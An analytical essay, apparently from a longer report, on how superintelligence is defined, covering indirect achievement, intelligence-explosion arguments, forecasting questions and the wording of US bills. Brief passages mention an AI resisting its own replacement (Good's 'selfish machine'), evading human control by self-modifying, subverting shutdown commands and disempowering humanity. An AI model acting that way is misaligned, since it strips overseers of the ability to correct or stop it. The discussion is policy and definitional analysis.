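An intellect's indirect reach is everything it could eventually do by first developing the means. Bostrom regards the three forms of superintelligence as having equal indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the other two. He thinks present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, provided that people can eventually build some form of superintelligence. For instance, people are far from being able to settle other galaxies today, but doing so may be within their indirect reach. The main difference is that any of the three forms could build the others sooner than people could build the first.

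### Good's inference

The best-known argument about indirect reach is in the 1965 paper in which Good defined the ultraintelligent machine. He needed only a couple of sentences for it, but it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
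4. People designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself.
5. The same is true of the next machine, and of each one after that.

If every machine builds the best successor it can, the result is Good's "intelligence explosion".

Step 4 has a gap. Good compared the machine with individuals, but no individual designs an advanced machine alone. A system could be a better engineer than anyone at the company that built it and still be worse than a thousand of the company's engineers working together. Running a thousand copies of the system might close this gap. The argument also assumes that a better machine is possible. Nobody can design a program that beats perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and intelligence in general may have a limit too, although it would be surprising if evolution had brought humans close to it.

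The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the assumption behind step 5 the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the forty-ninth will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who designed the first, on a scale where such ratios make sense. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, no machine will ever be more than 22 per cent more intelligent than those people.

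The history of science offers some evidence of diminishing returns. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Another, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought scientists had already done the easy work, because the first experiments were fairly simple and each later one was much harder.

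These figures show the effect of adding more scientists to a field, whereas Good's argument is about better scientists. Chalmers believes that small differences in design ability can matter a great deal. He contrasts Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. He still considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, and one example does little to remove it.

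### Whether skill at AI design is enough

Good's machine is superhuman at everything before it designs anything. The indirect criterion, which counts indirect achievement towards superintelligence, matters mainly for systems that do not start out superhuman at everything. According to Chalmers, a series of increasingly capable systems could in principle begin with one far below the human level overall, as long as it could improve itself or design a better successor.

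A system might therefore be superb at designing AI and poor at everything else. To analyse such cases, Chalmers separates an ability that can be used to increase itself, G, from an ability that people care about, H. For example, G might be programming and H might be finding new medicines. Increasing G helps with H only if a large enough increase in G reliably produces some increase in H. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

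G can also be linked to H indirectly, if G goes together with the ability to *create* systems that have H. The mathematics system will not become a better cook by proving more theorems, but it could build better cooking robots if it became better at engineering.

Even this weaker link may fail, because a series of AI designers could keep getting better at designing AI without any of them learning what comforts a patient with dementia, if nobody has recorded it. Some work also depends on slow physical processes, such as a drug trial that must follow patients for five years. Bostrom notes that where ingenuity cannot replace experiments, a superintelligence's advantage in technology may depend on its access to laboratories. Skill at AI design therefore satisfies the indirect criterion only if the gains continue for long enough and reach most human-relevant tasks in time.

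Self-improvement may not usually involve one system rewriting itself, even though the term suggests it. *Reframing Superintelligence*, an update to an earlier report on AI services, describes a more direct path in which AI helps to develop new AI. Language models already do some of this by generating data to train other language models, which improves the successor and leaves the original unchanged. A criterion that counted only changes to the original would miss this route, but counting the successor's work also requires deciding how much credit belongs to the engineers who ran the training.

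### What a system would in fact achieve

The indirect criterion is far too weak if it requires only that there be some plan the system could carry out that would lead to superhuman results. Almost any machine meets that condition. A superintelligent program, if one is possible, is a long string of characters, and a random-text generator could print it. A thermostat could click it out in Morse code if the room warmed and cooled in the right pattern. Similarly, anyone can turn a combination lock to the right numbers, but that doesn't mean they can work out the combination.

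The generator has no way to find the right string. Even if the program were only 1,000 characters long and the generator chose from 100 symbols, its chance of printing the program on any one attempt would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

Indirect achievement should therefore mean the performance that a system would in fact reach, if it pursued the task, by plans that it finds and carries out within a resource bound. In symbols, let

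I(s, t, B) = the average score that system s would reach on task t within the bound B,

taken over many attempts that each start from the system's present state. B sets the time, computing power, equipment and outside help that it may use. A system is superintelligent by the indirect criterion, relative to B, if I(s, t, B) is higher than the human score by the required margin on virtually all human-relevant tasks. (Someone who prefers a weighted total can put these scores into it instead.)

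The random-text generator fails because its average score is practically zero. A system that draws a perfect robot but cannot build it also fails. If people build the robot from the system's drawings, B must include their labour as outside help.

This version also doesn't require a sharp line between doing a task and preparing for it. A student who works out a sum on scratch paper is using a tool, and so is an assistant that writes ten lines of code to sort a list of names, but few people would call either result indirect. A small B leaves a system time only for quick aids like these. As B grows, the system can also build robots or train successors, so direct achievement gradually becomes indirect.

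### How the criterion collapses

A definition of superintelligence that counts results reached indirectly needs a time limit, because people might also reach such results by building a superintelligence. Without a limit, humanity would already count as superintelligent compared with people today, because it could eventually build and use a machine that far outperforms them. If the people in the comparison also had unlimited time, no machine could count as superintelligent, because they could build another just as good.

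Practical limits matter for the same reason when people simulate a superintelligence by hand, as the 1998 mailing-list post imagined. Bostrom points out that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to do this, given unlimited time and paper, but would presumably never come up with general relativity.

Genewein and colleagues try to prevent the collapse by limiting their human experts to ten years and 2010 technology. These limits mostly constrain the people. The machine has to finish in about a tenth of the time, but the wording doesn't seem to stop it from spending the first six months building a better machine. The benchmark therefore appears to let machines use the indirect route but bar people from the most powerful version of it. That is reasonable if the aim is to mark a clear step beyond what people could do in 2010, though it would not be a fair contest between a machine and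 people today.

### Testing the repairs

The simplest fix is to set a deadline. Suppose a system scores 40 out of 100 on a broad set of human-relevant tasks. It spends a week building tools that raise its score to 90, then stops improving. People improve more slowly but keep improving for longer.

| Deadline | System | Humans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 60 | Humans lead by 20 |
| One week | 90 | 62 | System leads by 28 |
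| Ten years | 90 | 95 | Humans lead by 5 |

Judged by direct achievement, the system is well below the human level. With a one-week deadline, it is far above it, and with a ten-year deadline it falls short again. If both sides improve steadily between these dates, the system overtakes people on the third day, and they overtake it again after about eight and a half years. The choice of deadline is therefore less arbitrary than it might seem, because an examiner can report the whole period during which the system is ahead. (Steady improvement is only an assumption. The human score might rise suddenly on the day people finished a powerful machine of their own.)

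The system and the people it is compared with can also have different deadlines. If the system gets a week and people get ten years, it loses 90 to 95. If the system gets a week and is compared with what people can do today, it wins 90 to 60. A definition that gives only the system's deadline doesn't specify which comparison to use.

A deadline prevents the collapse only if it is too short for people to build a superintelligence. One year would have been short enough in 1965. But if a company could build a superintelligence in six months, people could win a one-year contest by building one first. The deadline would then have to be shorter, or the definition would have to limit people to tools that existed by a set date.

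Giving both sides equal tools keeps a system from winning only because it had better equipment. It does not prevent the collapse, since people with equal tools and unlimited time could still build a superintelligence. If people may use every tool that exists, including the system itself, the test also becomes impossible to pass, because they could copy the system's answers to every task and never score lower than it does. The examiner therefore has to bar them from using the system or any copy of it.

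Chalmers fixes the human standard at current levels and classes people with brain implants or "technologically extended minds" as artificial. An engineer whose implant made her far cleverer than anyone alive today would therefore count as an AI, and her abilities wouldn't raise the standard for other AIs. It is hard to say where such extensions begin, since a notebook extends its owner's memory, but few people would call a mathematician who uses one artificial.

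The last repair, a ban on human help, prevents a system from being credited with other people's work. If engineers chose its training data, fixed its bugs and restarted it after every crash, the rise from 40 to 90 would be partly theirs. But a total ban would be too strict, because the mathematics system could not buy steel for its robot, while human cooks may buy their pans. A better rule would let both sides buy ordinary goods but not hire anyone to think about the task. This doesn't prevent the collapse either, because people could still build a superintelligence by themselves unless there is a suitable deadline or a fixed date for the tools.

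### Borrowed engines and hired experts

A language model that plays chess badly could send each position to a chess program and repeat the program's move. If B includes the program, the model's play is superhuman. But people with the same program could also copy its moves, so neither side would have an advantage. If the model instead wrote a strong chess program from scratch before the deadline and people could not, it would deserve credit for the program's play, just as the mathematics system would for the work of a robot it had built.

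The makers could also build the chess program into the model. Bostrom remarks that seeing feels effortless because people have specialised neural machinery for it, and that an artificial mind could have similar machinery for engineering or business strategy. We still say that a person can see, even though a specialised part of her brain does most of the processing. By the same standard, the built-in program is part of the model, and the model's chess is a direct achievement. The examiner has to decide what belongs to the system before the test begins, because otherwise the makers could turn a failure into a success by packaging the two programs together.

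A system with a large bank account could also hire the best human for each task. In the earlier example with three subjects, it could pay Ada to do the mathematics, Ben to cook and Dan to handle the law, for a total of 281. Chloe, the best all-rounder, scored only 230. If the standard were the best single person's total, a program that could do little more than look up names and send payments would outperform humans.

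This program would only equal the best person in each subject, so it fails a definition that requires it to do better. It also breaks the rule against hiring people to think. A system that could run a research institute better than any human director would be more impressive, but its superhuman skill would be in management. An examiner could count that skill as a direct achievement without also crediting the system with the researchers' discoveries.

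### Unwilling and forbidden systems

Three years before he published his definition, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

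A machine might refuse to do even that. What it would achieve if it pursued the task still counts under the definition of indirect achievement above, because a refusal reflects motivation rather than ability. Chalmers similarly calls anything that prevents a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems a "defeater". He separates a lack of motivation from unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources, and thinks motivation is the most likely reason an intelligence explosion might not happen.

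A system may be able and willing to improve itself but be prevented by its present conditions. If the only obstacle is a law or a supervisor's order forbidding it, the system still has the ability. Other cases are less clear. Chalmers acknowledges that a shortage of resources could mean either that the system has the capacity but can't use it, or that it never had the capacity.

For example, a software lock might prevent a system from changing its own code. If anyone with the password can remove the lock in a second, it seems odd to say that removing it gives the system a new ability. If the system needs a thousand times as many chips to improve, whether it already has the ability depends on whether B includes those chips. Bills that cover easily modifiable systems raise the same difficulty. An examiner could publish scores with and without the lock, and readers could choose between them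 based on whether they trust it.

### Rapid learning

Ordinary learning is the least indirect of these routes. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen defines AGI as a system "capable of rapidly learning" to do nearly all human intellectual tasks at least about as well as an intelligent person, and a superintelligence as one that can rapidly learn to do them far better. He excludes tasks that people already do almost as well as possible, such as noughts and crosses, and requires that "better" be reasonably well defined, which makes poetry a borderline case.

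On this definition, a system doesn't need to know any law when it is first given a legal problem. People also have to learn their skills, such as reading a chest X-ray. The system with scores of 40 and 90 could qualify if it improved by learning and if a week counts as rapid. Nielsen does not say how fast the learning must be. A month would be slow for learning the rules of a card game but very fast for learning surgery, so it might make sense to compare the system's learning time with a person's on each task.

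His comparison class is an intelligent person, which is a lower standard than the best person at each task, although "far better" makes up for some of the difference. He also leaves out the more ambitious indirect routes, such as designing a successor. The mathematics system would not qualify by building a cooking robot, because it would not have learned to cook. (Nielsen considers only intellectual tasks, so it would not need to.)

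*Reframing Superintelligence* criticises standard definitions for confusing learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what she can already do. In people the two usually go together, but a company can train an AI system and then release a fixed version that learns nothing more. Such a system could outperform everyone today and still be helpless with a new kind of problem. Another system could know almost nothing today but learn fast enough to outperform everyone next month. The first system ranks higher if the standard is direct achievement, and the second ranks higher under Nielsen's definition.

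The same distinction affects comparisons with AIXI, the ideal agent behind the Legg-Hutter measure. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the method used to train a language model, scored over the entire course of learning. A trained model has already done much of its learning, so comparing it with an AIXI that has seen no data would give the model a head start.

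### Better equipment and greater intelligence

One critic would replace the word "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence". The critic argues that faster processing, more memory and thousands of copies let a system do more, but that it still performs the same kinds of thinking. On this view, a system that improves itself gets closer to the upper limit of intelligence but never exceeds it.

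Chalmers accepts part of this. He treats speed and intelligence as separate, so speeding up a mind without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent. By that rule, Bostrom's speed superintelligence would be a very fast mind of ordinary intelligence.

The objection is mainly about what the word "intelligence" should mean, and it has little force against a definition based on performance. A system that outperforms all humans at nearly everything they want done meets that definition, whether it uses new kinds of thinking or the old kinds with more memory. The critic also says that people could understand any truly intelligent result, given enough time and background. That may be true, but a resource bound limits the time, and an explanation that takes 300 years to follow is of no use to someone who has to act on it within days.

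Tools do matter when deciding who deserves the credit. In the example with a one-week deadline, the system leads people by 90 to 62. If an examiner gives people the tools the system built, but not the system itself, and their score rises to 88, then most of the lead comes from the tools. The system still deserves credit for building them, but once other people can buy them, it is hardly better than anyone else. If their score rose only to 65, the lead would depend much more on the system's own ability to use the tools.

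### Being a superintelligence and building one

The online debate about "overwhelming superintelligence" gave another reason to distinguish direct from indirect achievement. The person who proposed the term mentioned, only in brackets, systems that might quickly become that powerful. Another participant objected that these need different treatment from systems that are already far beyond humanity. This participant thought that trying to control an AI is basically hopeless once it reaches some level of capability. A system that could build such an AI may still be below that level, so people could try to stop it from building one without their approval.

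The participant also thought that moderately superhuman systems could very likely build a far more powerful one within months or years if they were given or stole the necessary resources. It was not obvious that they could do so with extremely limited resources. The proposer replied that both kinds were worrying, though the second somewhat less so.

Calling both kinds of system superintelligent hides this difference. The term "superintelligence" is clearer if reserved for systems that already outperform all humans. The others can be described as able to build one within a stated bound, such as a year with 100,000 chips. This second description also identifies something that people could withhold. In the worked example, the system scores 40 on the first day, and an operator can keep it there by withholding the materials for its tools. A week later, it already has the tools and scores 90, so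 withholding the materials would come too late.

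## How forecasts and bills word the definition

Forecasters and lawmakers have to write definitions that other people can apply, perhaps years later or in court. Their definitions differ on all five choices: the comparison class, the margin, the problems and their weights, the resource bound, and whether indirect achievement counts. Some use "superintelligence" for systems that would not outperform all humans, and others use a different term for systems that would come close to doing so.

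### Seven days to learn football

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy, has had a question about superintelligent AI since 2021. To qualify, an AI must be able to do any task that people could do in 2021 "as well or superior to the best humans in their domain". The examples include professional sport, serving food, psychotherapy and science worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AI only has to match the best person at each task, so it can qualify even though some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, leave no room to do better than the best people.

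The AI may also perform tasks indirectly, for example by designing one robot that beats professional footballers and another that operates on brains. It qualifies if it can learn or invent the capacity for any given task in less than seven days, with internet access and about as much computing power as other AIs of its time. The mathematics system would fail if it needed a year in a machine shop to produce its cooking robot, but it might pass if a finished design were enough. The wording of the question includes "designing" such robots, and it is unclear whether anyone has to build them.

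On the same site, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks how long after "weak" AGI, a less demanding milestone, the first superintelligent AI will arrive. In October 2025 the forecast was 32.6 months. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020) asks the same about a superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions. The forecast was 22.4 months. An oracle does not have to do physical tasks such as playing football, so it makes sense that people expect it sooner. But the ten-month difference looks small next to the ranges, which were about 5 to 159 months for the oracle and 9 to 135 for the other system.

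The question about superintelligent AI resolves by "widespread media and historical consensus". When someone proposed a bet based on it, a commenter objected that such a consensus could form without AI automating any jobs. The proposer pointed to the list of tasks, which does seem to demand nearly full automation, but the journalists and historians who form the consensus may never consult that list. Their choice of words has also become weaker evidence since September 2026, when the US government began calling all AI "Super Intelligence".

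### Twice the gap

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts several milestones. An "automated coder" could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. A "superhuman AI researcher" could also replace the company's human researchers, and a "superintelligent AI researcher" would be far better than the best of them. The last two milestones cover virtually all cognitive tasks. One is a system at least as good as the top human experts, and the other is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must be much better than the best humans. Systems that are good at building AI have their own names, so nobody has to call them superintelligent because of what they might build.

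The notes to the model turn "much better" into a number. The gap between an ASI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, measured in standard deviations:

s(ASI) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median)).

If ability follows a bell curve and the best human is one in a million, that person is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. The ASI must then be about 14.3 standard deviations above the median, a level that one person in 5 × 10⁴⁵ would reach. No real population is that large, so AI Futures Project suggests imagining an endless supply of people from parallel Earths. The rule is much clearer than "greatly exceeds", but applying it requires assuming that ability still follows the bell curve far beyond the level of anyone who has ever lived.

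Chess ratings give a rough idea of how demanding this is. If the typical serious player stands in for the median professional, the best human is 1,340 points ahead, and an ASI would need a rating of 2,840 + 2 × 1,340 = 5,520. That is about 1,800 points above the best programs. (Even perfect play might not earn such a rating, in which case chess would have to be one of the exceptions.)

The best member of a small or poorly trained profession would be less exceptional, and so would set a low standard. The notes therefore define the median professional as the person who would rank at the median if everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, had trained for the job.

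The definition sets "virtually all" at 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States. The restriction to remote jobs excludes cooking and nursing, and if the 95 per cent refers to positions rather than kinds of job, a system could fail at every rare occupation and still pass. The system gets three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, which seems to allow it to build tools or train specialised copies of itself.

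Nobody can run the test as written, because it places a future system in the present day. This setting keeps the jobs and the human competition fixed, but anyone scoring the forecast will have to judge what the system would have done in 2025. Since mid-2026, the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. If governments slowed it down, a late arrival would not prove the forecasts wrong.

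### All tasks or all occupations

Surveys have used the abbreviation HLMI to mean different things. In the 2012–13 survey described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, it meant "high-level machine intelligence" that could do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it stands for "human-level machine intelligence" and means AIs that are better than humans at every cognitive task. Forecasters in that group's previous survey gave a median date of 2030. A system that matched the average worker in most professions, such as accounting and teaching, would meet the 2012 definition but fall well short of the newer one.

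The best-known figures for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Under their definition, HLMI exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Because the definition uses the plural "machines", a thousand narrow machines, each excelling at its own task, would together satisfy it even if none of them was a superintelligence.

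The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of being feasible by 2047. Respondents also forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for that did not reach 50 per cent until 2116.

The order of these dates is odd because occupations are made up of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. A consistent forecaster could put the automation of all occupations earlier than HLMI, but hardly 69 years later. The same order appeared in more than one year's forecasts.

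| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents made predictions for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may well make "all occupations" seem more daunting than "every task", which brings nothing particular to mind. That seems the most likely explanation, though the survey cannot confirm it.

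Some respondents may also have misread the question. Both versions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so respondents should have ignored whether employers would buy the machines. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the occupations figure as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. Busy researchers filling in a questionnaire could have made the same mistake.

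The form of the question had a large effect even when the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents gave the probability of HLMI by certain years, and the others gave the years by which HLMI would reach certain probabilities. The 50 per cent point was 34 years away for the first group and 17 for the second. That gap is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier and ChatGPT was launched. Quoting "2047" without the question leaves out information that could change the date by decades.

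HLMI does not have to exceed human performance by any particular margin, so it is not quite superintelligence. The survey's question about AI "vastly better than humans" across all professions comes closer. The median respondent gave such AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years of HLMI and a 60 per cent chance within thirty.

### A later panel and its vote

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer question, which a panel of AI experts and superforecasters answered in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is unusually precise. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

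Under the question's wording, AGI exists when more than half the panel vote that it does. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives, the two figures together imply only a 40 per cent chance by 2050. For a forecaster who held all the median views, including a 75 per cent chance by 2065 if it happens at all, the overall chance would reach one half in about 2057.

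A vote guarantees an answer, whereas historians may never reach a consensus. But respondents are then predicting their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. The institute had to reword an earlier report for this reason. Its experts had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say AI in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid progress, but the report had presented this as a 23 per cent chance of the scenario itself.

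A footnote to the 2026 results changes the definition by shortening it. It describes the AGI question as when AI will outperform "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The main text sets the bar at the 90th percentile, which one person in ten reaches, so the footnote's bar is much higher.

The panel's standard is also easier to meet than the 2023 HLMI standard, since it excludes physical work and allows a higher cost, but its median date is three years later. The surveys differ in their panels and in how their questions are resolved, so comparing them shows little about the effect of wording alone. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is better evidence of that effect, because both questions were in the same survey.

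### Tests, totals and pass marks

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test for this by scoring ten abilities, including mathematics, visual processing, speed and several kinds of memory. The abilities are based on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the score, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

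GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57 per cent. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and nothing for storing long-term memories. The total depends on how one divides the abilities. Three of the ten concern memory, and GPT-5 scored 4, 0 and 4 out of 10 on them. If those three counted as one ability, and the resulting eight abilities had equal weight, its total would rise to 65 per cent. A geometric mean of the ten scores would be zero because one of them is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

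"A Definition of AGI" uses a scale that ends at the well-educated adult, so it cannot show how far a system exceeds that level. The paper repeats Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence and supplies no tests for it. It lists superintelligence separately from "Replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, "more effectively and affordably" than people and so makes human labour economically obsolete.

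A system could be a superintelligence without being Replacement AI, or the reverse. One that far surpassed everyone at cognitive work but cost $100,000 an hour to run could be a superintelligence without replacing many workers. A fleet of cheap machines that did nearly every job 2 per cent better than people would be Replacement AI, but probably not a superintelligence, because 2 per cent is too small a lead to count as "greatly" better. The 2023 survey's definition of HLMI is closer to Replacement AI, because it requires machines to be cheaper than human workers and sets no minimum lead. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can do all the research needed to create a much better one, so their definition of superintelligence leaves out this ability, which is the main indirect route.

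Most definitions based on performance come with no tests. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines whether independent judges could use various definitions of AGI to reach a verdict. The study scores each kind of definition on five criteria:

1. Competent people could turn it into a test and agree on the result.
2. It requires breadth across domains that someone has fixed in advance.
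3. It states whether the system must act autonomously.
4. It specifies the people or other standard for comparison.
5. The threshold keeps its meaning over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal against it, and who may change it. Definitions based on outperforming humans do badly on this audit because they don't specify the tests, the rule for combining scores, or the pass mark, so whoever claims success can choose all three afterwards. The study then considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. These systems would qualify only under the definitions based on performance.

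Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another judge might give different marks. But anyone can check the main finding by trying to grade a system with Bostrom's definition. The test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues supplies what that definition lacks, though its equal weighting is debatable. The AI Futures Project supplies a pass mark and a quota of jobs, but no tests for each job.

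### A statement and two bills

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, concerns AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to the definition used here, except that it leaves out physical work. The signatories want a prohibition on developing such AI, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and until there is also strong public support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted this demand in a draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres. People can sign a letter like this without agreeing on a threshold for superintelligence, as long as they all have something far above the human level in mind. A regulator would need a threshold, and would also have to decide how many scientists make a broad consensus.

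Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, with one cosponsor from each party. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938* (2025), an AI counts as artificial superintelligence under the bill if it can work on its own for long stretches in open-ended settings, is at least as good as people at cognitive tasks in most domains, and could potentially evade human control by modifying itself. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it and had gone no further by mid-2026.

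The bill makes little use of that definition. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who refused, but it would not ban superintelligence. The requirement would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take nearly four months to reach that total. A company can calculate the number of operations before training begins, without comparing anything to a human. The bill uses the definition only to describe one of the things testers would look for.

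The definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would determine what is legal. The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they had not yet released the full text and that support for the bill was unclear. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the bill covers any AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" cognitive abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

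The table compares these wordings with those of the forecasters. For the Ban Act it shows only the first part.

| Wording | Humans to beat | Margin | Problems | Resource bound | Indirect achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2021 | Best at each task | None; a tie is enough | Any task people could do in 2021 | Seven days, resources typical of AIs at the time | Counts |
| HLMI, 2023 survey | "Human workers" | Better, by any amount | Every task, with exceptions such as jury service | Must cost less than a worker | Not mentioned |
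| ASI milestone, 2025 | Best human | Twice the gap from median to best | 95% of US remote jobs | Three months, a large company's resources | Seems to count |
| AGI, 2026 panel | 90th-percentile professional | Better, by any amount | 90% of non-physical tasks in each non-physical occupation | Up to five times the human cost | Not mentioned |
| Statement, 2025 | All humans | "Significantly" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None | Not mentioned |
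| S. 2938, 2025 | "Human" | None; a tie is enough | Most domains | None | Must be able to modify itself |
| Ban Act, 2026 | "Human" | None; a tie is enough | A "broad range" | None | Counts if modification is easy |

Only the ASI milestone has a numerical margin. None of the wordings weights problems by importance. Several set a quota instead, such as 95 per cent or "most", and whether a machine meets it depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Requiring "every task" avoids that difficulty, but a single failure, such as being unable to calm a frightened child before an injection, would disqualify a machine.

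### Matching a human

"Match or exceed" is a much easier standard to meet than outperforming all humans. The machine that lost to Ada, Ben and Dan in their own subjects does not outperform all humans, but it exceeds a typical person in all three subjects, and even Chloe, the best all-rounder. If "human" in the bill means a typical person or Chloe, rather than a specialist, the machine's performance counts as superintelligent.

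A system exactly as good as an average office worker at a broad range of office tasks would also seem to qualify. In this report's terms, that system is roughly AGI, or slightly less if the range is narrower than "most cognitive tasks", so the bill would ban AGI under the name of superintelligence. Even the sponsors seem to confuse the two. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office that accompanied the summary, describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". Under that wording, a system that only matched the average office worker would be legal.

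The sponsors could defend the lower threshold as a safety margin. If systems well above the human level are hard to control, and developers cannot predict exactly how capable the next one will be, a ban has to start below that level. That is a reasonable argument for banning AGI, but voters who support a ban on "superintelligence" may have something closer to the Statement's definition in mind.

### Easily modified systems

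The words "can easily be modified to exhibit" make the Ban Act's definition an indirect criterion, because a system can meet it without yet having the capabilities. Without this clause, a company could build a superintelligence, add a software lock that kept its performance below the human level, and legally sell it along with the password to remove the lock.

This wording goes further than the indirect achievement discussed earlier, which covers only plans that the system itself finds and carries out, because it lets anyone do the modifying. The mathematics system might never find a plan to improve its legal reasoning, but if an engineer could give it that skill and several others in an afternoon, the wording would already cover it.

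The word "easily" serves as the definition's limit on the resources a modification can use. Without a limit, the definition would include nearly every computer. But "easily" specifies no time or budget, whereas Metaculus allows seven days and the ASI milestone allows three months. Removing a software lock is clearly easy. A half-trained model that needs three more weeks in a data centre is harder to judge, because finishing the training would be routine for the company that owns the data centre and impossible for almost anyone else.

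What counts as easy also changes. A modification that takes a team of specialists a year in 2026 might take one person with better tools a weekend in 2029. A system that was legal on its release could then become illegal without being changed, and if the developer had published it for anyone to download, nobody could recall every copy. A fixed bound, such as a month's work with the tools available on the release date, would prevent this, but the system would stay legal even after better tools had made it dangerous.

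### What each text would cover

Some hypothetical systems show how much the three texts differ. The entries for S. 2938 refer only to its definition of superintelligence, not to the testing programme, which would cover any of these systems trained with enough computing power.

| System | Statement | S. 2938 | Ban Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program that beats everyone | No | No | No |
| An assistant as good as an average office worker at most office tasks, but unable to work for long unsupervised | No | No | Probably |
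| The mathematics system, which cannot cook | No | No | Depends on what else it can do |
| A system far better than everyone at all cognitive tasks, but unable to modify itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| A hacking system that could bring down every government, but can do little else | No | No | Yes, under the second part |

The fourth system would meet any ordinary definition of superintelligence, but S. 2938 appears to exclude it because the bill requires all three abilities. That exclusion makes sense for a programme focused on loss of control, though it would be strange in a ban.

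This part of the Ban Act would cover the hacking system because of what it could do to people, rather than how it compares with them. It resembles Fox's test of whether an AI can outwit people in a conflict, but doesn't require the AI to be motivated to do so. The summary includes disempowerment "by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", and "undermining" could be read broadly. A program that spread convincing rumours about an election might undermine a government without disempowering humanity. On the more natural reading, the program would remain legal, because the summary includes undermining the government only as a way of bringing about the disempowerment that the bill forbids.

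The announcement would also ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands." In the summary, the new federal agency only supervises the removal of such abilities. A mediocre program that could copy itself to another computer before someone switched it off might therefore be illegal under the announcement but only need that ability removed under the summary.

### Reasons and objections

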